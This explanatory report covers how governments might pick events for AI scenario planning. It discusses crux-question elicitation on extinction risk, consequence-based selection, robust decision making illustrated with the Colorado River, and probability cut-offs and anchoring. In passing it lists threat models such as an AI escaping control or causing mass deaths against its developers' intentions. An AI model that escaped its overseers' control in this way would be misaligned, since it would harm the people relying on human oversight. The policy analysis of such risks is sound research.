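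Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each participant estimated the risk of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The participant chose the best event, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later years. The researchers offered $1,000 for any interview that led to one of the most valuable questions. A separate team of writers turned the suggestions into 75 resolvable questions, because experts have little practice wording questions that way.

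To find the best of these questions, eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose some for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. In the end, superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

The researchers call their measure "value of information", but it ignores decisions. It is the share of a person's uncertainty about the outcome that the answer is expected to remove. In simplified notation:

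share removed = 1 − [P(c) × H(U if c) + P(not c) × H(U if not c)] ÷ H(U)

Here c is the earlier event, U is the outcome, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The insurers' sign would reduce uncertainty about Taiwan's exports by 21%. The questions about extinction scored much lower, as this selection shows.

| Question | Came from | Average share of uncertainty removed |
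|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, against everyone's intentions, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
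| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.10).

The averages depend heavily on a few people. One superforecaster gave the second question in the table a score of 25%. This person thought the event had a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without this answer, the average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept it because an outlier in such a small group may represent a view shared by others in a larger group. That is reasonable, but the size of the advantage over the platforms remains very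 uncertain.

The platforms' questions were also an easy standard to beat, because users had mostly written and chosen questions that interested them, and nobody had selected the questions as signs of extinction risk. Every score depends on how people say they would change their minds, and researchers can't check whether they actually do so until some of the questions resolve.

The events a scenario team chooses to watch would also depend on whose ratings it uses. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated subsets of the questions, and the most informative one for them was whether the world would still lack an aligned, very capable AI in 2070. Knowing the answer would remove 14.71% of their uncertainty but only 0.37% of the superforecasters'. The experts' average estimate of the risk was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

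Quick screening was also unreliable. As a check, the researchers had included two randomly chosen questions that scored badly in the first round. One, about AI systems buying goods on their own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. A team that drops candidate events after a minute's thought could easily lose some of the best.

In the last part of the study, which comes closest to a scenario set, seven superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of four high-scoring events. They would be 10.7 times as worried about extinction if all four happened, and about 0.3 times as worried if none did. The survey kept every combination and showed how much each would matter, whereas cross-impact balance would have kept only the combinations that sustain themselves.

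The top-scoring question has a drawback for planning. A disaster that kills a million people may be strong evidence about extinction, but a government would want to have acted well before it. The measure does not account for how early a warning comes, although a less informative sign in 2027 could be far more useful than a highly informative one in 2050.

The method is also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest holding shorter interviews with fewer questions, or having language models do some of the work. *CruxBench* tests whether AI models can find such questions about events that have not happened yet.

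### Evidence from trials and from use

The conditional trees study compares questions with other questions. A comparison between a scenario set linked to forecasts and an ordinary set on the same issue would matter most to planners, but nobody seems to have published one. Two teams could build these sets from the same list of candidate events, and judges could check some years later which set had included the events that mattered and which had led to better plans. Neither the Foretell trial nor the 2023 Metaculus workshop had a second team.

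The closest evidence is about how scenarios affect forecasts. Fildes describes a study of the Syrian refugee crisis in which people wrote scenarios and derived forecasts from them, but better scenarios did not lead to more accurate forecasts. He also cites an experiment in which reading optimistic or pessimistic stories biased people's forecasts. Any procedure that shows forecasters the scenarios first risks the same bias. A team could avoid some of it by giving forecasters only the questions, but it would then lose their comments on the scenarios.

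Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, also find little evidence that scenarios reduce bias in forecasts. They suggest that the scenarios in past studies may have been too short, and that the forecasters had not helped to write them. But they argue that combining scenarios with quantitative forecasting models can make the models more useful, because it exposes inconsistencies that need resolving and reveals assumptions that people should understand and monitor. For instance, if a model projects that AI agents will do half of all office work by 2029, writing a story about how that happens could reveal that the model assumes very fast growth in computing power.

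There is little evidence that officials have used these procedures. Scoblic and Tetlock thought the greatest barrier was organisational, because daily business keeps officials focused on the present. Page and colleagues called Foretell a proof of concept. At the end of 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) described the year's progress as groundwork for combining the crowd's views with RAND's expert analysis. According to the programme's archive, its estimates informed RAND research and policy analysis, but no public account seems to name a decision that officials changed because a cluster of forecasts had shifted.

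In May 2026, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) was still making the case to American intelligence analysts that forecasting can complement scenario planning without replacing it. By then, RAND had closed the programme behind Integrated Strategic Forecasting, which depends on repeated updates, so any agency that adopted the idea would have needed a plan for keeping its forecasts going.

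## Selecting events for their consequences

Planners who disagree about how likely an event is may still agree that it would do great damage and that they are not ready for it. They can then choose events mainly by consequence, and use probabilities only to rule out impossible events or decide close cases. Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach to American policymakers in their March 2026 review of AGI forecasting for RAND.

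### Plausible, consequential and demanding

Their rule, which they take from defence planning, is to plan for scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and require preparation, particularly those for which nobody has prepared adequately. Military planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan, or to another attack like that of 11 September 2001, without waiting for agreement on the odds.

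Recent history offers some support for selecting events for their consequences. Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders rarely get to choose what to care about. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's global commitments until the September 11 attacks, and Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions across the Arab world drew the United States back in. RAND chooses crises in a similar way for its AGI exercises. Each scenario is both an acute crisis for American national or economic security and a signpost, an event that shows where things are heading.

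Forecasts can still help structure scenarios under this rule. A trend in computing power can help show which futures are possible by 2030, and a dispute between forecasters can supply a driver. Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional forecasts, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would change that chance.

They give several reasons for not waiting for better probabilities. Experts who look at the same data reach very different conclusions about AI, and may continue to until AGI arrives or plainly fails to. Preparing too early may also do less harm than preparing too late. For example, a government that hires people in the 2020s to evaluate AI systems would still benefit from their expertise if transformative AI did not arrive until 2050.

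Finally, they argue that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. They therefore warn against building plans around "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". Slow progress, for example, is tempting for officials to expect because it would require them to change little.

However, planning for one difficult scenario is poor preparation for another that is difficult in a different way, so a set needs variety as well as severity. An influenza pandemic, a demanding scenario, topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not anticipate people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The RAND review itself largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue, and does not develop a scenario in which they stall, although a collapse in AI investment (E) would also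 be difficult.

Defence planning also has a weakness that a government could copy by accident. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how the Pentagon's official scenarios need approval from all the armed services. Once the services have agreed, nobody wants to reopen the negotiation, partly because a new scenario might make some service's existing programme look bad. Planners then stop considering uncertainties that the negotiators left out, which defeats the purpose of having scenarios.

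### What preparation is worth

RAND's rule does not include a formula. One way to make it exact is to calculate how much loss a government can expect to avoid by preparing:

value of preparing = probability × loss × share of loss avoided

For the theft of a leading model (F), this is 0.20 × 50 × 0.7 = 7.0. The table uses the same invented numbers as before for all six events.

| Candidate event | Probability | Loss avoided if the event happens | Value of preparing |
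|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI automates most AI research | 0.60 | 12 | 7.2 |
| F: Thieves take a leading model's weights | 0.20 | 35 | 7.0 |
| D: An AI-aided attack blacks out a grid | 0.12 | 36 | 4.3 |
| B: Taiwan's chip exports stop | 0.08 | 45 | 3.6 |
| E: Investment in AI collapses | 0.25 | 12 | 3.0 |
| C: The US and China agree binding limits | 0.07 | 10 | 0.7 |

A and F are in the top three under all three rules. The remaining place goes to the investment collapse (E) when events are ranked by likelihood and to the halt in chip exports (B) when they are ranked by impact and uncertainty. Under the current rule it goes to the grid attack (D), because preparation would avoid 60% of a large loss.

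The likelihood rule ranks events highly if they will probably happen, even if they do little harm or nobody can do anything about them. The rule based on impact and uncertainty gives high ranks to uncertain events that would cause large losses, so it is useful for choosing what should differ between scenarios. The value of preparing is higher for events that a government can do something about. If the chance of event A rose to 95%, A would drop down the ranking by impact and uncertainty, but the value of preparing for it would rise to 11.4.

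RAND's rule is looser than this formula because it ignores an event's probability once the event is judged plausible. A government that ranked the events only by the loss it could avoid would choose B, D and F. It would leave out the automation of AI research, the most likely event on the list, unless it made that a background assumption in every scenario.

Third place is also uncertain under the formula. The halt in chip exports (B) overtakes the grid attack (D) if its probability is above 9.6%, and the Delphi panel described earlier raised its estimate from 8% to 12% after one expert mentioned shipping insurers. At 12%, preparing for B is worth 5.4. The formula also leaves out the cost of preparing. At 8%, subtracting the stockpile's cost of 3 leaves B with 0.6, and if protecting the grid cost 4, D would have 0.3.

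### Letting a plan's failures choose the scenarios

A more thorough method is to start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails. Researchers at RAND developed this method, called robust decision making, for problems where people cannot agree on probabilities. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explains that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

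RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* divides the work into four steps. Suppose the hypothetical government plans to keep a six-month stockpile of chips. With invented numbers, the steps would go like this:

1. Officials and analysts agree on the goal, the possible actions, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them. The goal might be to keep hospitals and power companies supplied. The uncertain factors might include how long exports stop and how fast demand for chips grows.
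2. A computer runs the plan through 1,000 futures, each with a different combination of values for those factors. Nobody has to say which of them are likely. The plan fails in 200.
3. An algorithm looks for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. It might find that the plan tends to fail when exports stop for more than nine months and demand has at least doubled. This step is called scenario discovery, and the description becomes a scenario that someone can write up as a story.
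4. Officials compare the plan with alternatives, such as a larger stockpile. They may then change the plan and begin again, because the new plan will have different weaknesses.

Analysts judge a description by two measures. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description, and density is the share of matching futures in which the plan fails. If 180 futures fit the description above and the plan fails in 150 of them, coverage is 150 of the 200 failures, or 75%, and density is 150 of the 180 matching futures, or 83%. Adding more conditions usually raises density but lowers coverage and makes the description harder to follow.

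This method selects events that would make a plan fail. A three-month halt in chip exports might be much more likely than a ten-month one, but it would not become a scenario if the plan included a six-month stockpile of chips that was large enough to cover it. A government with a different plan would therefore get different scenarios.

When officials compare plans, they often look for a robust one, which Popper defines as a plan that performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide variety of plausible futures. A common measure is regret, the gap between a plan's result in some future and the result of the best plan for that future. If a small stockpile leads to a loss of 30 in a long export stop and a larger one leads to a loss of 10, the small one has a regret of 20. Popper warns that a plan with no regret can still turn out badly if the alternatives are all worse.

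Officials consider probability only in the last step, if at all, when they can ask how likely the failure would have to be to justify fixing it. If the larger stockpile costs an extra 2 and saves 20 in the scenario, it is worth buying if the scenario's probability is above 10%. Two officials who put the probability at 15% and 40% can agree to buy it without settling their disagreement.

If a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, that does not mean it has a 20% chance of failing, because the analysts decided how many futures with long export stops to include. They can easily forget this when they see the results on a chart. Like Polyscene, the algorithm cannot find a danger that nobody put into the model.

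### Drought on the Colorado River

One of the most extensive applications concerns the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people in the American southwest. Agreements between seven states and with Mexico allocate 16.5 million acre-feet of its water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). In 2010, the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's main dams, began studying whether the river could meet these demands until 2060.

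Analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate, making 23,508 futures. The flows came from historical records, reconstructions of the distant past and climate models. For the three states on the lower river, one test of failure was whether the surface of Lake Mead, a major reservoir, fell below 1,000 feet.

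The existing way of managing the river was vulnerable when the long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought in which the average was below 13 million. Planners who had written a wet, a medium and a dry scenario could have missed the importance of the eight-year drought. The study called this scenario "Low Historical Supply" because the historical record already contained such conditions, which shows that a search for failures can lead to familiar events.

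The analysts then tested four packages of measures such as desalination and water conservation. The model added measures only when reservoir levels or recent river flows dropped below set thresholds. In futures where the water supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A third, with more environmental measures, cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

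Follow-up work in 2015 added probabilities as a final step. If the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need more drastic measures, such as water markets or new technology. Officials who accepted this result only had to agree on whether the chance was above or below roughly 30%, rather than on an exact figure.

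The river's managers still use these methods. To compare options for the rules that will replace those expiring in 2026, analysts simulated each option with 400 sequences of river flow, according to the website of their modelling software, RiverWare (2026). The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes testing how well each option meets its goals across a broad range of flows and in which flows it is likely to fail. The bureau assigns no probabilities to the flows because scientists disagree about how likely each one is.

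The outcome so far is mixed. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) concludes that the current rules, adopted in 2007, are not robust enough. In critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs. After four years of talks, the seven states had not agreed on long-term rules, so the bureau proposed a ten-year framework that it can adjust. Supporters of robust decision making hope that it will help people agree on decisions even when they disagree about the future, but agreement is harder when each state knows that some of the cuts will fall on its own farms and cities.

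### What the method would need for AI

A government that wanted to do the same for AI would need a plan specific enough to fail, a measurable definition of failure, a range for each uncertain factor, and a model that connects the factors to the outcome. The main obstacle is the lack of such a model. The Colorado analysts had a monthly simulation of the river and its 12 reservoirs, and long records of the river's flow. There is no comparable model of how the theft of an AI system leads to damage, or of how much a given defence would help.

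The model does not have to predict the future well, though. An early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used a model with 30 uncertain inputs, whose projections of mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The researchers tested policies in 1,611 futures and found that a tax combined with subsidies was generally the safer choice. A tax alone did better only if climate damage was small and new technologies faced few obstacles. However, all 1,611 versions of the model reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, and there is no such record for AI that could be used to rule out bad models.

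A government could start with a forecasting model of AI research, such as the AI Futures Project's, and vary the speed of automation to find out when yearly inspections of AI companies would come too late. But the model would not help it plan for other events, such as theft or blackouts.

Mengesha and colleagues used a method that needs no simulation. They chose four types of threat: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each type, they set three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm is intended, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. They aimed for variety and ignored likelihood. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they favoured the more severe ones.

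For each scenario, they then rated abilities a government might have, such as containing AI systems that are already deployed. The ratings covered whether an ability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others. With these ratings, a government can try different rules for setting priorities. It might prefer abilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or only those it would need in the worst cases.

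Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities capable of stopping the crisis. Mobilising institutions could do that in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use could do it in 32%. If the broad agreement among the rules holds up, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept.

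That condition is still very uncertain. The team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, each at most twice, and treats the results as an illustration. It also preferred threats with a clear trigger or tangible harm, which makes slow changes less likely to be included. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that most of the scenarios fit the British government's *Take-off* future better than *Slow Burn*. Selecting events for severity can make a set one-sided even when nobody has used probabilities to choose them.

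### Threat models and theories of victory

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance, proposes a version of this approach for existential risks from AI, which include human extinction and permanent disempowerment or dystopia. Researchers would first choose "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine which strategies make sense, and combine them into scenarios. They would then judge each strategy using "threat models" and "theories of victory". A threat model describes a path to catastrophe, such as an arms race or an AI that escapes control, and a theory of victory describes a path to avoiding catastrophe.

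For example, researchers could create nine scenarios by crossing three timelines (AGI in about five years, in about 20 years, or business as usual) with three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Slowing AI down to gain time for safety research could be vital if AGI is five years away and safety is hard, but might only delay the benefits if safety is easy. Researchers would miss this if they considered the timeline and the difficulty separately.

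The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law with 486 combinations of parameters, so its researchers examined most of the parameters one at a time. Another team had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. It asked experts to forecast each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. This reduced the number of scenarios but made likelihood a criterion again, and Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts.

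A theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. To be sustainable, a path has to keep lowering the yearly risk of catastrophe. If a treaty held that risk at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would still be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful than threat models, because it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than one that avoids many. Theories of victory also give planners a reason to include favourable events.

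The proposal reviews possible methods but does not use them to test a strategy. Its focus on existential risks would also be too narrow for most governments. A large cyber attack does not count as existential, although Convergence Analysis accepts that lesser disasters can weaken a society's ability to deal with greater ones. A ministry responsible for a power grid would need to include much less severe events.

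### When the loss is a guess

Choosing events by their consequences puts more weight on the estimate of loss, which may be less reliable than the estimate of probability. Forecasters can build a record of accuracy on whether events happen. Estimates of how much an unprepared country would have lost are much harder to score, because the country either prepared or did not, and only one outcome can be observed. If the loss from a halt in chip exports could be anywhere from 45 to 180, the value of preparing would range from 1.8 to 7.2, which would rank the event anywhere from fifth to tied for first.

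Estimates of an event's probability can differ more than estimates of the loss it would cause. In the conditional trees study, the experts worried about AI gave extinction from AI a probability 68 times as high as the superforecasters did. Estimates of the loss from extinction could rarely differ that much, at least when people count only those alive at the time.

Any event can also get onto the list if its imagined loss is large enough. An event with a one-in-a-million chance and a loss of 10 million scores 7.0 if preparation would avoid 70% of the loss, which is the same score as the theft of a leading model. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

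One remedy is to require a mechanism for each event. Before the theft of a model goes on the list, someone should be able to explain who would want the model, how they could get past the company's security and what they could do with it afterwards. This is different from requiring a minimum probability, because an unlikely event can have a clear mechanism. But a skilled writer can make a far-fetched chain of events sound sensible, so someone outside the team should check whether each step is plausible.

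Planners can also cap the loss. Mengesha and colleagues use only three levels of severity: national, global catastrophe and existential. An existential scenario gets a 3, however many future lives someone might attribute to it. If the hypothetical government capped losses at 100, the one-in-a-million event would score 0.00007 and drop off the list. The drawback is that all losses above the cap count as equally bad. A government that wants some protection against the very worst could reserve one scenario for it, so that the choice of the other scenarios doesn't depend on how large a loss someone imagines.

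Preparation can itself do harm, which the value of preparing does not include. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that only large companies can afford to follow, obstacles to publishing open models, and research that nobody pursues. The last is especially easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that were never made. If security rules against theft slowed useful research, and that harm were scored at 5, the value of preparing for F, the theft, would fall from 7.0 to 2.0 and F would drop to fifth place.

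Favourable events score low because this formula, like the one for impact and uncertainty, ignores gains. The agreement between the United States and China (C) scores only 0.7. Suppose a country with trained inspectors and a negotiating position would also gain 60 more from the agreement than a country without them. That adds 0.07 × 60 = 4.2, which raises the score to 4.9 and moves the agreement from last place to third. If planners can't estimate such gains, they can reserve one place in the set for a favourable event.

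Even with the gains included, the formula treats an event's probability as fixed. That is reasonable for an earthquake, but a government may be able to make an agreement more likely. If the scenario begins after the signing, officials would learn how to benefit from the agreement but little about how to bring it about.

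## How probability estimates narrow what planners consider

Planners who choose events by their consequences still need a list to choose from, and probability estimates affect which events get onto that list and how seriously people take them. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) describes an early case at Shell, where Jefferson became chief economist in 1974. In January 1971, Shell's planners produced a "probabilistic approach" to forecasting how much money governments would take from oil exports. They apparently could not conceive of a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985.

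Jefferson says he had told one of Shell's chairmen to expect oil at $10 to $12 a barrel, and that prices after the 1973 war rose about as far as he had anticipated. He was recalling his guess half a century later, but the price limits come from a document. A manager who relied on that document would have had no reason to ask how a refinery would cope with oil at $10.

### What a cut-off removes

Suppose the hypothetical government drops every event with less than a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2030. That removes the halt in Taiwan's chip exports (B, 8%) and the agreement between the United States and China (C, 7%). If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 14% (1 − 0.92 × 0.93). This is higher than the 12% chance of the grid attack (D), which stays on the list.

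The problem grows with the length of the list. Thirty independent events with a 3% chance each would all fall below the cut-off, yet the chance that at least one of them happens is 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). If all thirty had a single cause and always happened together, the chance would be only 3%. For real lists, the chance is in between, because a war, for example, makes several other disasters more likely.

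Whether an event passes can also depend on how the list defines it. If the list divides the grid attack into attacks by foreign states (7%) and attacks by criminals (5%), both fail, although the overall risk to the grid is the same. The planning period matters too. At a constant yearly risk, an export stop with an 8% chance in four years has a 15% chance in eight, so a government planning eight years ahead instead of four would keep it.

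A cut-off also leaves out how much damage an event would do. With the government's invented numbers, an export stop has an expected loss of 0.08 × 90 = 7.2, and a grid attack has the same expected loss, 0.12 × 60 = 7.2. The government would still prepare only for the grid attack, because only its probability is above the cut-off.

People often apply cut-offs unintentionally by rounding small probabilities down to zero. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) give the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a report for the Brookings Institution. The FBI and the American aviation regulator had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act on them because they "found the plot highly unlikely".

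A set of three scenarios cannot include thirty unlikely events, so planners have to leave some out. But one preparation may help with several of them, as backup generators do in a blackout whatever its cause. Before dropping a group of unlikely events, planners should therefore ask what the country would need if any of them happened.

### Blanks and anchors

Planners can also leave out an event because nobody has given it a probability. The theft of a leading model (F) is hard to turn into a question that a prediction market could settle, so a government that took its figures from markets would have no probability for it, and any formula that multiplies by probability would omit it. In the earlier calculation of what preparation is worth, the theft accounted for 7.0 of a total of 25.8, so omitting it would remove more than a quarter of the total.

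A rough probability range is more useful than no estimate. If officials can say only that the chance of a theft is between 5% and 40%, the value of preparing for it is between 1.75 and 14. The theft could then rank anywhere from fifth to first, so they would at least know that it needs more work.

Once people have a number, they tend to stay near it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a forecaster's median date for the automation of AI research is 2031. A team might place the automation in 2031 in its middle scenario, 2029 in its early one and 2033 in its late one. If the forecaster also saw a 10% chance of 2027 and a 25% chance of a date after 2040, the scenarios would leave out both possibilities. Many readers of *AI 2027* anchored on the year in its title, although the writers' medians were later by the time they published it.

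Montgomery and Nelson warn that planners can anchor on one scenario even when they have several. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) report in *Living in the Futures* that this happened at Shell. By the mid-1970s, Shell's sets commonly had three scenarios, and managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess. From 1989, the company usually wrote two.

Scenario writers may also anchor on older forecasts. In January 1973, after two years of scenario work, the highest oil price in any of Shell's scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. That was more than twice the 1971 limit for 1975, but well below Jefferson's guess. The planners may have been adjusting upwards from the earlier figures, or have shared the industry's view of what was possible.

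### Forecasts that people act on

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues write that models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. If such a model persuades investors that AI will soon automate research (A), they may pay for the chips that bring the date forward. The forecast then looks accurate, partly because of the money it attracted, and scenario teams have less reason to write about a stall.

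A forecast can also prompt actions that make it wrong. Suppose AI companies are alarmed by a 20% estimate for the theft and improve their security until the chance is 8%. At the next update, the theft falls below the government's 10% cut-off. Officials stop asking about it, companies cut their security budgets, and the chance rises back towards 20%. The government could avoid this by recording two estimates, one with the current defences and one without them.

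Scenarios can have similar effects without probabilities. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who reported that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely event. Planning for such an attack meant keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

Popular estimates also spread errors. If ten ministries base their scenarios on the same median date, a mistake in that date affects ten sets of plans. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI forecasting draws on a narrow range of methods and disciplines. They would like historians of technology, econometricians and cognitive scientists to contribute, and they want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

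They are somewhat encouraged that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, because agreement between independent methods is stronger evidence than one method alone. But like the British and OECD scenario sets, these methods are only partly independent, since traders and survey respondents can read the models.

### The dispute over using probabilities at all

Shell dealt with this problem by leaving probabilities out of its scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers write that Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, who led the work, knew of an American tradition that gave each future a likelihood and a French one that concentrated on what should happen. They avoided both and required only that a scenario be plausible. At first, Wack accepted anything his team could not rule out by logical argument, but this produced too many scenarios to be useful. Some AI teams have followed Shell's example,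 including the Centre for Future Generations, which considered using likelihoods but decided against it.

Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, reports Jefferson's practical reason for the refusal to assign probabilities. People focused so much on the probabilities that they lost interest in examining unlikely futures, even ones that could do great damage.

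Shell's planners also had a theoretical objection to probabilities. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde explain in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* that probabilities presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and the planners did not believe that anyone could write such a list for the distant future. Suppose a team gives Taiwan's chip exports in 2030 a 70% chance of being normal, a 22% chance of being reduced and an 8% chance of having stopped. Someone then points out that exports might continue, but only to buyers that China approves. If this has a 10% chance, the other three have to shrink to about 63%, 20% and 7%, although nobody has learned anything about them directly.

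The usual remedy is to add a category called "other". The economist G. L. S. Shackle, who attacked the use of probability from the 1940s onwards, replied that such a category only admits that the list is incomplete. He was right that nobody can test a plan against "other", but the probability assigned to it still has some use. A team that puts "other" at 30% should keep more money uncommitted than one that puts it at 5%.

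Shackle proposed a different scale, which he called potential surprise. A person rates how surprised they would be if an outcome happened, from not at all to completely astonished. On a scale from 0 to 10, the team might give normal exports a 0, reduced exports a 2 and a complete stop a 7. If the team then thinks of another outcome, exports controlled by China, and gives it a 6, the other ratings stay the same.

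To choose between strategies, the person looks for the gain and the loss that stand out most under each, considering both their size and how surprising they would be. The person then compares the strategies by these gains and losses. Shackle wrote to Jefferson about the "essential unity" of this approach and Shell's method.

His objection applies to mutually exclusive outcomes, however, and the events on a list of candidates usually aren't mutually exclusive. When the government added a seventh event to its list, a blackout caused by a faulty AI system, it didn't need to change the other six probabilities. The problem is more serious for a team that wants to give each of its finished scenarios a probability, because three or four scenarios never cover everything that could happen.

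Reducing the old figures can also be right. If the team overlooked a real possibility, its earlier estimates were too high. A surprise rating also cannot be compared with a cost. Stockpiling chips was worthwhile if the chance of an export stop was above 6.7%, but a surprise rating of 7 out of 10 could mean a chance above or below that.

Shackle also argued that probabilities based on frequency are little help with what he called crucial decisions. These decisions change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can repeat them and count the results. When one country chooses a weapons system, for example, its enemies respond, and the same choice never comes up again. But forecasters can still build a record across hundreds of questions that each come up only once. If the events to which someone gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, that person's next 20% estimate is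 informative, at least for similar questions a few months or years ahead.

In that 2017 paper, Derbyshire thought that Shackle's ideas could settle the debate. Those ideas depend on the same sharp distinction between risk and uncertainty that several of Scoblic and Tetlock's commentators relied on. By 2025, Derbyshire and his co-authors considered this distinction redundant in risk analysis, since a person can give a subjective probability to anything. They still object to methods that need a list of every possibility in advance. Planners can address this narrower objection by treating their list as unfinished.

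Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that planners need not choose between the two concepts and should combine them in various ways. They trace the dispute to three cultural divides: words versus numbers, people who want to predict versus people who think prediction is impossible, and scenario planning as an art versus scenario planning as a science. Their position seems the most practical, and the Foretell trial used a similar approach, collecting forecasts of particular quantities without giving any scenario its own score.

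### Three words and two ranges

Shell's approach depends on "plausible" meaning something wider than "probable". Derbyshire and four co-authors tested this in September 2021 with 264 graduates recruited online. Participants saw cause-and-effect diagrams and current figures for monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median house price in the United Kingdom. They gave a high and a low value for each, six months or a year ahead. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and another "surprising" ones. The task imitates the stage of Intuitive Logics in which experts choose the extreme outcomes of each cluster.

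The table shows the results for house prices, which started at £264,244. Each number is the average of the answers to a simple diagram and a more complicated one, because the diagram's complexity made no significant difference.

| Word in the question | Average low value | Average high value | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £231,600 | £307,500 | £75,900 |
| Plausible | £221,800 | £313,300 | £91,500 |
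| Surprising | £191,200 | £384,600 | £193,400 |

People gave a range about twice as wide for "surprising" as for "plausible". The "surprising" range differed from the "plausible" range by 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and from the "probable" range by 0.85, which are fairly large effects. For COVID deaths, the differences were only 0.29 and 0.33.

"Plausible" produced a wider range than "probable" only for house prices, and the difference was small (d = 0.27, p = 0.039). That p-value matches a test for a difference in one direction only. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For COVID deaths, the difference was smaller and not significant (d = 0.19).

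People can tell the two words apart when they think about them. In a questionnaire afterwards, the group that had worked with "plausible" distinguished statements about a coherent and compelling story from statements about strong evidence and past frequency. But the distinction had little effect on the numbers they gave.

The COVID results are much less reliable than those for house prices. Among people who saw the simple diagram and the word "surprising", the average range was 39,935 deaths a month, with a standard deviation of 124,269, which suggests a few people gave very large answers. With the more complicated diagram, "surprising" produced a slightly narrower average range than "plausible" (10,120 against 10,739). The effect therefore seems to depend on a small number of participants.

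Two columns in the published tables also appear to be mislabelled. Their headings describe differences from the starting figure, but for house prices that would put the average "probable" high value at more than £560,000, over twice the current price. The paper defines the range as the sum of the two differences, whereas in the tables it equals one column minus the other. The columns make sense only as the estimates themselves, so the table above presents them that way. The labels should not affect the comparison between ranges.

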